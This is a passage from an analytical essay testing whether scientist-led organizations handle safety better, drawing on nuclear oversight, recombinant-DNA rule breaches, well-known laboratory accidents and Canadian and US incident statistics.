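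That arrangement lasted until the 1980s, when journalists reported worker safety violations and contaminated air, soil and water around the weapons plants. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* traces these problems to 40 years with little outside oversight. Congress created the Safety Board in 1988 but gave it much weaker powers than the NRC has. It can review safety standards, investigate accidents and send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond but may reject them. It can't fine anyone or close a building. The Spokesman-Review reports that GAO nevertheless found the board's advice "carries significant weight".

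A separate regulator has less reason to favor an industry than an agency whose job is to promote it, but it can still grow too close. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty, a step that a promoter would have been reluctant to take. But when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the NRC had been open for four years, and a presidential commission found that it still cared too much about licensing new plants. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection that later revealed that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision to allow the delay.

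The Safety Board's record is more mixed. After the Board issued a recommendation in 2009, the Energy Department strengthened the Plutonium Facility against earthquakes. In 2013 the Board's staff found nuclear material stored wrongly in one room there, which led to the first, partial pause. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* reports that supporters credit the Board's advice with preventing accidents and saving millions of dollars, though prevented accidents can't be counted. The Board had been in place for 25 years when Los Alamos was down to a single qualified criticality engineer. Because the Board could only advise, it took a telephone call from the official who controlled the budget to stop the work.

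The past two years have shown how fragile an advisory body is. The Safety Board has five seats and needs three members to issue formal recommendations. It has had fewer than three since January 31, 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that by July 2026 it had one member, Patricia Lee.

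That month Lee told Congress that the Board's problems in getting information were the worst in its history. According to DNFSB (2026), the Energy Department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. It had also withdrawn the staff's access to safety calls they had long joined, and blacked out parts of reports from its Nevada site. The Board could not complete its review of a Texas plant's electrical testers, which protect nuclear explosives from stray current. Department officials replied that some of the material was internal or preliminary, and that some of it concerned buildings outside the Board's remit. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding an occasional document, but not for excluding the Board's staff from the calls.

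The department has also loosened its own rules. In August 2026 it revised 46 directives for its laboratories and plants and cancelled four others, saying it wanted to hold contractors to results rather than procedures. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the changes weaken safety protections and end standardized injury reporting.

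The Board's limited access may not support Amodei's contrast between scientists and entrepreneurs, even though the energy secretary, Chris Wright, founded an oil-services company. The Board says the department cooperated fully for most of the past three decades, and most of the secretaries in that time were politicians, lawyers or administrators rather than scientists. They worked under the same law as Wright, which entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" but gives it no way to compel a secretary who refuses. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November 2026.

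## Does caution reach the laboratory bench? Broken rules and accidents

Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died before Los Alamos had a firm rule against assembling plutonium by hand. Biologists who worked with recombinant DNA, however, had rules from 1976 that their own profession had asked for. The biologists' conduct is therefore a fair test of the fourth premise, that scientists' caution reaches daily practice, including the work of students and technicians.

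Researchers mostly followed the rules. But in several of the best-documented failures, the head of the laboratory caused the problem or kept quiet about it, contrary to the question's assumption of a careful director and a careless student.

### The insulin gene

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), William Rutter chaired the biochemistry department, and Howard Goodman ran the laboratory where Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher, did the experiments. The NIH guidelines let them put mammalian genes only into plasmids that NIH's director had certified. In January NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new and better plasmid, pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it. Ullrich heard by telephone that pBR322 was approved and started work, not knowing that certification was a separate step.

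Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, treats this first breach as an honest mistake. The researchers' later conduct is harder to excuse. Ullrich and others learned on February 4 that NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On March 1 an NIH official told Goodman plainly that nobody could use pBR322 yet. Rutter then telephoned a deputy director of NIH, and they decided against a formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria that month. Meanwhile, Goodman was discussing the insulin work with Genentech and Eli Lilly. His notes of a call to Genentech on March 15 include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

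Neither Rutter nor Goodman told the university's biosafety committee. Its chairman heard rumours in May through a technician in Rutter's laboratory, but the committee still didn't realize that anyone had broken a rule. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, phoned to ask about it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that by then other scientists were wondering how the group had finished so fast. NIH and the university both investigated and took no further action.

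More details came out when the university sued Eli Lilly over the resulting patent. In December 1995 the trial judge found that the group had knowingly kept using the results and published them as the product of a certified plasmid, partly for commercial reasons. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA. The judge didn't believe them, because in March 1977 they had sent each other registered letters saying that they would keep it. The judge also ruled that the university couldn't enforce the patent, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, reversed that ruling in 1997. It accepted that the group appeared to have used pBR322 but held that this didn't affect whether the invention deserved a patent.

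The breach put nobody in danger. Tests showed that pBR322 was at least as safe as the alternatives, and NIH certified it that July. The group's containment was fine, but its failure to report the breach properly mattered. Congress was then considering whether to regulate the field by law, and it didn't know about this evidence that scientists might not be able to govern themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have led to much stricter legislation.

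Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School committed a lesser offence but faced heavier consequences. He had helped to write the guidelines and said openly that the dangers were "imaginary". When an environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators then concluded that he had misled his own biosafety committee about the state of his funding, but had followed the guidelines throughout. Thomas was the most outspoken sceptic, so a scientist's attitude was a poor guide to compliance here.

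### The wrong virus and two patients

In August 1980 Ian Kennedy of the University of California, San Diego, acknowledged that he had violated the guidelines by cloning Semliki Forest virus. He had permission to work with a related virus, Sindbis, which the rules treated as less dangerous. Both Science News' *The Wrong Virus* (1980) and the Associated Press' *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* describe the cloning as a mistake. The university suspended him for a day, but it did so to secure his laboratory after somebody stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from it. He resigned soon afterwards, and the university never fully established how the mix-up had happened.

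Martin Cline, who headed the blood-disease department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), deliberately broke the rules. He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. The university committee that protects people in medical experiments had to approve the work. It spent 14 months on his proposal and consulted four outside experts, after letting Cline reject any who were direct competitors. All four thought the experiment was premature.

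In July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy without waiting for the committee in Los Angeles to decide. The committee turned him down the day after he finished. He had used recombinant DNA after telling the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not. According to Cook-Deegan, the treatment had almost no chance of helping them. Neither patient seems to have suffered lasting harm, and both lived for more than a decade on other treatments.

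Rumours spread among blood specialists, and an ethicist at NIH rang Cline, who denied everything. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline gave up his chairmanship and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach NIH's report on the affair to his funding applications. Cook-Deegan considers this a fitting punishment for someone who probably acted for the sake of his reputation.

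These cases come from a field in which thousands of people were doing experiments, and Cook-Deegan calls the guidelines a "remarkable success". By his account, researchers are known to have broken them only twice, once by accident and once on purpose, and companies followed them voluntarily. That is a good record, though probably not quite as good as he says. His count leaves out the Kennedy case, and three of the cases in this history became public through a journalist or a campaigning group, so any breach that no outsider heard about would be missing from every count.

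### Elm trees in Montana and a roof in Oakland

By the 1980s researchers wanted to test altered microbes outdoors. The NIH guidelines generally prohibited this, although the National Academies note that from 1978 the NIH director could allow exceptions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also began to require permission for such tests.

Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, thought he had a bacterium that could protect elms from Dutch elm disease. Time's *The Renegade Researcher* explains that he knew he needed EPA's permission and that getting it could take months. In June 1987 he injected the bacteria into 14 young elms on campus anyway, and told the university's biosafety committee afterwards. He called this "civil disobedience". In *Strobel: 'I Have Acted in Good Faith'*, he argues that the bacteria fell outside NIH's definition of genetic engineering.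 That may be right, but it doesn't answer the complaint that he acted without EPA's permission.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Chastizes Professor for Bacteria Test* (1987), the EPA sent Strobel a letter and, for a year, required him to find a co-sponsor for any experiment he proposed to the agency. This was the harshest penalty the law allowed for a first offence. He had the trees cut down and burned, but maintained that they were harmless (Los Angeles Times' *Gene Test on Alfalfa Plots Faces U.S. Probe*). His colleagues criticized him severely, but the university's president told Brock, in *Campus Reacts to Strobel*, that he was not upset by the notoriety.

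Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, California, had done much the same thing two years earlier. It had altered a bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on crops. In February 1985 its researchers injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its offices without asking EPA. EPA (1985) approved outdoor trials of the product that November, unaware of the rooftop test. When the test came to light early in 1986, the company's research director, John Bedbrook, told a House subcommittee that his staff had thought the trees would contain the bacteria. "With hindsight," he said, the company should have asked (Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits* (1986)).

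EPA withdrew the permit and fined the company $20,000, one of the largest fines ever imposed on an agricultural research company. Synapse's *Genetic Releases Fuel Controversy* (1986) reports that EPA also accused the company of deliberately falsifying its application, in part by leaving out signs that the bacteria might have damaged the trees. EPA later settled for a smaller fine and dropped that charge. The chief executive, Joseph Bouckaert, called the affair "a minor incident" and said the company could move its research abroad.

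The company behaved slightly worse than the professor, because it let EPA rely on an application that didn't mention the test, while Strobel admitted what he had done within weeks. But Strobel broke the rule knowingly and was proud of it, whereas the company apologized. Their punishments differed mainly because they had broken different legal requirements. Scientists made the decision in both places, so a company run by a businessman may still leave its experiments to researchers.

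### Four accidents among scientists

None of these breaches is known to have made anyone ill. The accidents that did cause illness are better evidence of whether caution carries over into daily work, because official inquiries examined them in detail.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, which had by then disappeared outside laboratories. A month later she became the last person known to have died of it. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory run by Henry Bedson, a respected virologist. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to reduce the number of laboratories holding the virus, and Bedson's was due to close at the end of the year.

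The official inquiry, led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter, found that Bedson had told WHO that his smallpox work was declining when it had increased sharply, as he tried to finish before the deadline. WHO inspectors had told him that his rooms fell short of their standards, but they asked only for changes in procedure. A British government advisory group had twice allowed the work to continue. Shooter thought the virus had probably reached Parker through a service duct, but the prosecution failed to prove this and the university was acquitted. The work stopped only when Parker fell ill. Bedson, who had helped identify the virus in her samples, killed himself in quarantine.

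At Texas A&M University in February 2006, a worker cleaning an aerosol chamber became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, debilitating fever. She didn't normally work with *Brucella*, but the researchers had asked her to help because she knew the equipment. Doctors took about two months to diagnose her. The university then had to tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health agency, immediately, but it did so a year later, after Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, had asked for its records under the state's open-records law. Hammond then found that the university had also not reported that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the germ that causes Q fever.

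The CDC stopped the *Brucella* work in April 2007 and all the university's work with select agents (the pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register) in June. Its inspectors found missing vials, unapproved experiments and people working without clearance, and the university paid a $1 million fine. The university's president at the time of the infection was Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, so it was scientist-led only in the sense that researchers ran the programme. People in the programme knew about the infection and didn't report it.

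In the spring of 2004, two researchers at the national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people worldwide the year before. One was a postgraduate student who travelled home by train while ill. Her mother, a doctor, caught the disease while nursing her and died. Nine people fell ill altogether, and the authorities isolated or monitored about a thousand more.

Chinese investigators traced the outbreak to a team that had taken SARS virus out of high containment and worked with it in an ordinary laboratory. The team believed it had killed the virus, using a method that nobody had properly tested. Blood tests later suggested that two other employees had caught SARS in February without anyone noticing. The institute was also slow to report that its staff were ill, although researchers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS in their laboratories within the previous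 eight months. The government closed the institute in April. The epidemiologist Li Liming resigned in July as head of its parent body, China's centre for disease control.

CDC itself made a similar mistake ten years later. In June 2014 one of its laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them and sent the extracts to colleagues in less secure rooms. The laboratory had borrowed the method from a group that used it on a less hardy bacterium. Staff checked for growth after 24 hours and saw none, but they happened to leave the plates in the incubator for another week and then saw anthrax growing. Dozens of people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody became ill.

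While looking into this, CDC's senior managers learned of a worse error. The agency's influenza laboratory had accidentally mixed the dangerous H5N1 bird flu into a much milder strain and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory, where it killed chickens. The Agriculture Department laboratory told the CDC scientists in May, but they didn't tell senior managers for about six weeks. An internal inquiry concluded that the scientist who prepared the sample had probably hurried through a 90-minute procedure in 51 minutes, with a heavy workload and a meeting to get to.

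Thomas Frieden, the physician who directed CDC, made both errors public, closed the two laboratories and halted shipments of dangerous material from all the agency's high-containment laboratories. This is the best response in the group by the definition of caution used here. But CDC had known since at least 2006 that its laboratories sometimes sent out live germs they thought were dead, and Frieden acknowledged that the agency had missed the pattern.

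### Accidents under soldiers and a vaccine company

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, and killed more than 60 people who lived or worked downwind. According to a second-hand account from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, someone had removed a clogged filter, and the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the security service removed hospital records. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had taken part in the Cambridge debate, at first found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and showed that the spores came from the plant.

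Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent other laboratories anthrax that it had irradiated to kill the spores. In May 2015 a Maryland company found live spores in its sample and told CDC. The Pentagon then retested Dugway's stock, and about half of the batches contained live spores. Dugway had shipped such material to nearly 200 laboratories over more than ten years. Nobody fell ill. The Army's investigators blamed complacency at Dugway and faulted a former commander, a career officer, for playing down earlier incidents.

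The largest outbreak came from a commercial plant. In the summer of 2019, a state-owned factory in Lanzhou, in north-west China, used expired disinfectant while making *Brucella* vaccine for animals. Live bacteria escaped in the factory's exhaust air and drifted towards a veterinary research institute. Students and staff there started testing positive in November, and by the end of 2020 more than 10,000 people in the city had tested positive. Officials stopped production in December 2019 and later withdrew the factory's licences for the vaccine. The company apologized and disciplined eight people.

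The Soviet government behaved far worse than anyone in Birmingham or Texas, because it lied for 13 years about an accident that had killed dozens of people. Dictatorship and an illegal weapons programme probably explain that difference better than having generals in charge. Otherwise the two groups of accidents look much alike. The Army at Dugway, the virologists in Beijing and the anthrax laboratory at CDC all trusted a method of killing pathogens that they hadn't checked well enough, and at Dugway and Lanzhou, as in Texas, outsiders discovered the problem. These seven accidents were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show which kind of leader has more accidents.

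### Why careful people have accidents

Scientists' independence makes it easy for a laboratory's problems to go unreported. A principal investigator chooses the staff and methods, and usually also has to report any failures. The 1976 NIH guidelines required principal investigators to report any significant containment problem to NIH in writing. In the insulin case, the principal investigators were Rutter and Goodman, so NIH was relying on them to report themselves even though they had a patent and a discovery to lose.

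A safety committee can correct for this only if the scientist has to listen to it. Cline, a department chairman, had a history of confrontations with the committee that reviewed his work, and he won a say in who advised it. Cook-Deegan says a local committee can struggle to stand up to a "local star" who brings in money and publicity, and recommends sending the most difficult cases to a national panel. CDC staff faced a milder form of the problem. Outside advisers Frieden appointed after the 2014 errors found that the agency's safety office lacked laboratory expertise and that some employees were afraid to report accidents. CDC then created a senior safety post reporting directly to the director.

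Time pressure did harm under different kinds of leaders. Bedson's laboratory had a closing date, the flu scientist had a meeting to attend, and Strobel didn't want to lose a season. Ullrich's group was competing hour by hour with a team at Harvard, while the NIH committee that approved new plasmids met four times a year. A regulator can reduce this pressure by deciding faster. If NIH had certified pBR322 in February, Rutter and Goodman would have had no violation to conceal.

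The slow acceptance of small deviations is harder to cure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named it the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had grown used to damaged seals. People take a shortcut, nothing happens, and they conclude that the shortcut is safe. Their reasoning isn't stupid, but with rare accidents it is badly misleading. Suppose that a shortcut has a one in 1,000 chance of infecting someone, and that a laboratory takes it twice a week for two years, or 208 times. The chance that nobody gets infected is

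0.999^208 ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

Four out of five laboratories would therefore see no infections in two years, which would make the shortcut seem harmless. Across 50 laboratories, the same shortcut would cause about ten infections. Dugway's staff shipped anthrax for a decade without making anyone ill, and Slotin had brought plutonium close to the critical point many times before his screwdriver slipped. Scientists ought to be better than most people at recognizing that such evidence is misleading, but each of them mainly sees their own laboratory. An inspector who visits 50 laboratories is better placed to notice the risk.

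Surveys suggest that laboratory workers' good intentions about safety are only loosely connected to their habits. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) describes a small Canadian study in which 88% of laboratory workers said that safety was a high priority where they worked, but 27% said that they never assessed the risks before an experiment. In other studies, between 25% and 38% of laboratory workers had had an accident or injury that they hadn't reported to their supervisor. A laboratory may therefore have had accidents even if its director has heard of none.

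### Sheharbano Sangji

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was drawing tert-butyllithium from a bottle. The chemical catches fire on contact with air. Some spilled and set her clothes alight, and she died of her burns less than three weeks later. She was not wearing a lab coat, had not clamped the bottle, and was using a plastic syringe rather than a glass one.

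Ménard and Trant trace the causes beyond her own actions to the laboratory, the university and chemistry as a discipline. The head of the laboratory, the chemist Patrick Harran, knew that she had little experience of working on her own, but said that he had not trained her to handle such chemicals. A more senior researcher who may have given her some general advice didn't follow the manufacturer's instructions himself and thought he had never read them. It isn't clear that anyone had ordered her a lab coat. The university didn't officially require protective clothing, and it had put Harran's group in temporary rooms that were 30% to 40% too small. In the previous 14 months, UCLA had also failed to tell the state's safety regulator about two similar accidents in other laboratories, in which students without proper protection had suffered burns and cuts. Published chemistry papers that use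 tert-butyllithium also rarely mention the danger.

UCLA's safety officers had inspected the laboratory two months before the fire, noticed that people weren't wearing lab coats, and asked Harran to correct this. But they lacked the standing to stop his experiments until he did, or perhaps weren't in the habit of doing so.

Because each person held a small part of the responsibility, it was hard to hold anyone to account. The state regulator fined UCLA about $32,000. Prosecutors then brought criminal charges against the university and Harran, which was almost unheard of for an academic laboratory accident. The university settled in 2012 by accepting responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, promising better safety measures and endowing a scholarship in Sangji's name. Harran agreed in 2014 to do community service and pay $10,000 to a burns centre, and the court later dismissed the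 charges against him. He said he was responsible for the laboratory but had not committed a crime. Both claims seem reasonable, even though the death was preventable. More than ten years later, Ménard and Trant found no sign that academic chemistry had fundamentally changed its approach to safety.

### No deaths since 2003

The best counterevidence is the safety record of the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates them in the United States, reports that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of regulated work with select agents. At the end of 2024, it oversaw 230 organizations, and 8,902 people had permission to handle select agents. Laboratories reported 273 releases that year, a term that includes any possible exposure of a worker, and none made anyone ill.

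This is an impressive record. Thousands of people have worked with anthrax, plague and Ebola virus for two decades, and they must have followed the rules nearly all of the time. The famous accidents were rare exceptions in all that work. The number of reported releases is also partly a good sign, because it shows that laboratories are reporting them, whereas the scientists at Texas A&M got into trouble for reporting nothing.

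However, the claim doesn't cover illness among laboratory workers, such as the *Brucella* infection in Texas, germs that aren't on the list, or weakened strains that the program has exempted. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with an exempt strain. The bacteria were harmless to most people because they couldn't take up iron properly, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that caused iron to build up in his body. Under the program's rules, his death rightly doesn't count against its record, even though he caught the plague at work.

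The record is also weak evidence for self-governance. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that the program is the only part of US laboratory biosafety oversight backed by legal penalties. The program's staff carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some inspections are unannounced, and the FBI checks everyone who wants access. Scientists in these laboratories do the careful work knowing that an inspector may arrive and can recommend closing the laboratory.

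The illustrative 80% for the fourth premise seems about right, or even a little low, for laboratories under that kind of supervision. A figure nearer 40% would be more sensible where the head of the laboratory is the main safeguard, as Rutter, Bedson and Harran were. The head is the main safeguard in most university chemistry, most privately funded biology and nearly all AI research.

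## Do organizations led by others do worse? Incident rates compared

The fifth premise is that organizations led by non-scientists do worse than those led by scientists. Settling this would take comparable incident rates rather than famous accidents. Canada comes closer to having such rates than almost any other country, and at first sight its figures contradict the premise.

### One law for every Canadian laboratory

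In Canada, a laboratory needs a licence to work with human pathogens or toxins above the lowest risk group, and it must report every incident in which a worker may have been exposed to one. Universities, hospitals, companies and government laboratories all report to the Public Health Agency of Canada on the same forms. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024, which affected 132 people.

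| Sector | Licences, 2024 | Incidents, 2024 | Incidents per 1,000 licences, 2024 | Mean rate, 2016–2023 | People affected, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government public health | 42 | 11 | 261.9 | 165.3 | 22 |
| Government animal health | 17 | 3 | 176.5 | 123.7 | 3 |
| Hospitals | 166 | 26 | 156.6 | 106.5 | 63 |
| Academic | 221 | 24 | 108.6 | 106.9 | 19 |
| Other government | 48 | 1 | 20.8 | 36.7 | 1 |
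| Private industry | 523 | 6 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 24 |
| Government environmental health | 33 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |

In 2024, academic laboratories reported about 9.5 times as many incidents per licence as companies did. Companies reported only six incidents that year, but both sectors' average rates over the previous eight years were almost the same as in 2024, so the gap wasn't due to one unusual year.

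Most incidents do little harm. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) covers 361 incidents from 2016 to 2022, 84% of which the laboratories had rated as negligible or minor. Of the 781 people affected, 96% didn't become infected, and nobody reported a lasting illness. The ratings are subjective, and a laboratory has some reason to play down its own mistakes, but the low number of infections supports them. The Canadian rates therefore mostly reflect needle pricks, spills and people not following procedures. They are useful evidence about everyday containment, but very weak evidence about whether an organization would refuse to make a dangerous new virus.

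A laboratory's incident rate seems to depend heavily on the kind of work it does. Among government laboratories, those doing public health work averaged about 16 times the incident rate of those doing environmental health work between 2016 and 2023. That difference is larger than the one between universities and companies. Tran and colleagues also found that many workers had opened culture plates on an ordinary bench without knowing that the plates contained a more dangerous germ. Hospitals face this risk whether or not a doctor runs them, because they have to identify whatever their patients have caught.

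### How far to trust a gap of 9.5 to 1

The number of licences is a poor measure of how much hazardous work people do. Tran and colleagues had no figures for the size of each facility's workforce, so a university department full of students may count the same as a start-up with one freezer. They also couldn't estimate how many incidents go unreported. (One incident from 2018 took more than five and a half years to reach the agency.)

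An example shows how much these two unknowns matter. Suppose that the average academic licence covers three times as much handling of pathogens as the average company licence, and that universities report twice as large a share of their incidents. Then the real gap in risk is

9.5 ÷ (3 × 2) ≈ 1.6, or about 1.6 to 1.

Both assumptions are illustrations, because nobody has measured either number. If each were a little over three, the gap would disappear altogether.

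American figures offer a rough check on the amount of handling. At the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, academic institutions made up 36% of the 230 organizations it oversaw and held 3,517 approvals for individuals to handle select agents. Companies made up 17% and held 1,221. That is about 42 people per academic institution and 31 per company, a ratio of roughly 1.4 rather than three. If the ratio is 1.4 and universities still report twice as large a share of incidents, the Canadian gap would be about 3.4 to 1. But select agents are a small and unusual group of germs, and the number of people with access is only loosely related to how often they handle them. A ratio of three remains possible for ordinary pathogens, though it looks a bit generous to the universities.

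Reporting could easily differ by more than a factor of two. US laboratories filed 16 reports of lost or released select agents in 2004 and 269 in 2010, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). Incidents themselves are very unlikely to have increased 17-fold in six years, and CDC officials thought the rise in reports probably came from telling more laboratories about the reporting requirement.

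Universities may not report incidents more faithfully than companies, however. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says recent research suggests that academic laboratories under-report. If universities reported only half as large a share of their incidents as companies, the gap would double to about 19 to 1 before any adjustment for the amount of handling. Adjusting for reporting could therefore widen or narrow the gap, so 1.6 shouldn't be treated as the true figure.

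Counting affected people instead of incidents narrows the gap without any assumptions about handling or reporting. In 2024, Canadian companies had 24 affected people across 523 licences, or about 0.05 per licence, while academic laboratories had 19 across 221, or about 0.09. The academic rate was therefore less than twice the company rate. But the academic count must be too low, because there were 24 academic exposure incidents and each involves at least one person by definition. With at least 24 people affected, the academic rate would be about 2.4 times the company rate or more.

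The average company incident affected four people. Tran and colleagues suggest that more people may have been working on the task or standing nearby. Companies may also be more likely to report an incident when several people are involved than when one person pricks a finger. The data don't show which explanation is right, and with only six incidents, one large accident could account for most of the people affected.

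USAMRIID, the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, has better data because it counts how often people enter its high-containment rooms. According to CIDRAP News, people entered its BSL-3 rooms 40,631 times in 2010 and had 34 safety incidents, or about one for every 1,200 entries. If every Canadian licence holder kept such a count, we would not have to guess how much handling takes place.

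To compare incident rates, laboratories would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. USAMRIID's rate in its BSL-4 rooms rose almost fivefold in 2011 because it began recording small holes in outer gloves. To learn what share of incidents goes unreported, someone independent would have to compare medical records and logbooks at a sample of universities and companies with the reports that reached the agency.

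### What the American records leave out

The US program's annual report for 2024 does not separate incidents at universities from those at companies or government laboratories. It attributes 83 of that year's 273 releases to registered laboratories and 190 to unregistered ones, such as diagnostic laboratories that come across a select agent in a sample. The United States does publish the number of workers by sector, whereas Canada publishes incidents by sector but not the number of workers. The US program must know which laboratories sent in the reports, so it could probably publish a comparison of incidents across sectors.

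Audits don't rely on laboratories to report themselves. In 2004, auditors from the US health department reviewed 15 universities that held select agents and found 11 breaking at least one federal rule (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations*, 2006). Eight had incomplete records of their germs or of who had entered the rooms. Officials at one university said they couldn't verify the inventory because they had nobody qualified to do it safely.

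The same auditors then checked eight state, local, private and commercial laboratories and found all eight breaking the rules (HHS Office of Inspector General's *Summary Report on State, Local, Private, and Commercial Laboratories' Compliance* (2008)). The universities fell short in an average of 1.7 of the five areas checked, compared with 2.4 for the other laboratories.

This is the best evidence for the fifth premise, but it isn't strong. If the two groups were equally good, there would still be about a 15% chance that the only four institutions to pass were all universities. The second group mixed companies with state and local government laboratories, and the published summary doesn't identify which were which. The universities may also have had more warning, since the auditors had found serious weaknesses at 11 universities in 2002. The audits were mainly about security and paperwork.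 A laboratory with a messy logbook may still handle anthrax carefully, although a missing name makes it harder to trace, after an accident, who was in the room.

Data are even scarcer for chemistry and other academic research outside the select-agent rules. Ménard and Trant could find no researcher, university, regulator or professional body that had compiled the yearly number of accidents in academic laboratories. US and Canadian workplace safety agencies receive and investigate accident reports, but none had analysed them as a whole, and the main US agency's rules don't cover everyone who works in a university laboratory. The US Chemical Safety Board had recorded 120 accidents in academic research laboratories since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. That list includes only accidents serious enough that universities had to report them, and it can't be used to calculate an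 accident rate.

### What researchers report about their own habits

In 2011, a little over two years after Sheharbano Sangji's fatal accident, UCLA set up a Center for Laboratory Safety. The center helped organize an international survey that about 2,400 scientists answered. In the early results, 86% believed their laboratories were safe places to work, yet just under half had been injured there, in ways ranging from animal bites to inhaling chemicals (Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*).

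Imke Schröder of UCLA and her colleagues later compared the American respondents by sector. The sample sizes below come from UCLA's announcement of the study, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), and the percentages come from Ménard and Trant.

| | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Assessed risks beforehand | 18% | 36% | 43% |
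| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

Academic researchers came last on all three measures. The industry sample is small, but if all 120 people in it answered the question about assessing risks, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, far less than the 25-point gap between industry and universities.

The survey's main weakness is that nobody checked the answers. Ménard and Trant point out that people are tempted to overstate how often they wear goggles because they know they are supposed to. They recommend watching people at work instead, which none of the studies they reviewed had done. If everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, the true percentages are lower but the gap remains. The gap would be misleading if company employees exaggerate more, perhaps because companies are more likely to punish people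 who admit to breaking a rule. That could explain a few points of difference, but probably not a rate of risk assessment more than twice as high.

It is less certain that these habits prevent accidents. Ménard and Trant found no good data on how protective equipment relates to the number or severity of accidents. A chemist who always wears a lab coat will presumably suffer fewer burns, but they raise the possibility that people who feel protected take more risks. The sectors may also differ in how many of their researchers need protective equipment, since someone who spends the day at a microscope has less use for goggles than someone who distils solvents.

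The survey also compared academic laboratories with one another. According to UCLA's announcement, 72% of junior researchers whose principal investigators didn't actively support safety reported seeing or suffering at least three major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose principal investigators checked that people were working safely. Both figures seem too high, because only 30% of all respondents to the international survey had seen an injury that needed a medical professional. The announcement may have left out some detail about who answered this question, or people may have used "major" loosely. The direction of the difference is more believable than its size. But a student who has seen several accidents may be more inclined to think badly of the boss, and Schröder warned that the relationship was "not necessarily causal".

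If the finding is causal, it helps explain why a scientist's training is a poor guide to safety. The attentive and inattentive principal investigators had similar training, but differed in whether they went to see what was happening in their labs.

### Company laboratories have scientists too

The survey respondents were all researchers, in every sector. People who run experiments at a drug company usually have the same degrees as those at a university, and so do their immediate supervisors. A comparison between sectors therefore mostly reflects differences in scientists' working conditions, and is of little use for comparing scientists with non-scientists in the laboratory.

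Those conditions could easily produce the gap. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) lists features that make academic laboratories unusual, including the academic hierarchy, pressure to produce results, and outside influences such as funders, journals and competitors. Universities also train beginners. In Canada in 2024, the students involved in exposure incidents had a median of zero years of laboratory experience, compared with 8.5 years for technicians. A company can hire people who already know how to handle a needle and dismiss those who won't follow the rules. Ménard and Trant knew of no case in which a university had dismissed a principal investigator, or a funder had turned one down, because of a poor safety record.

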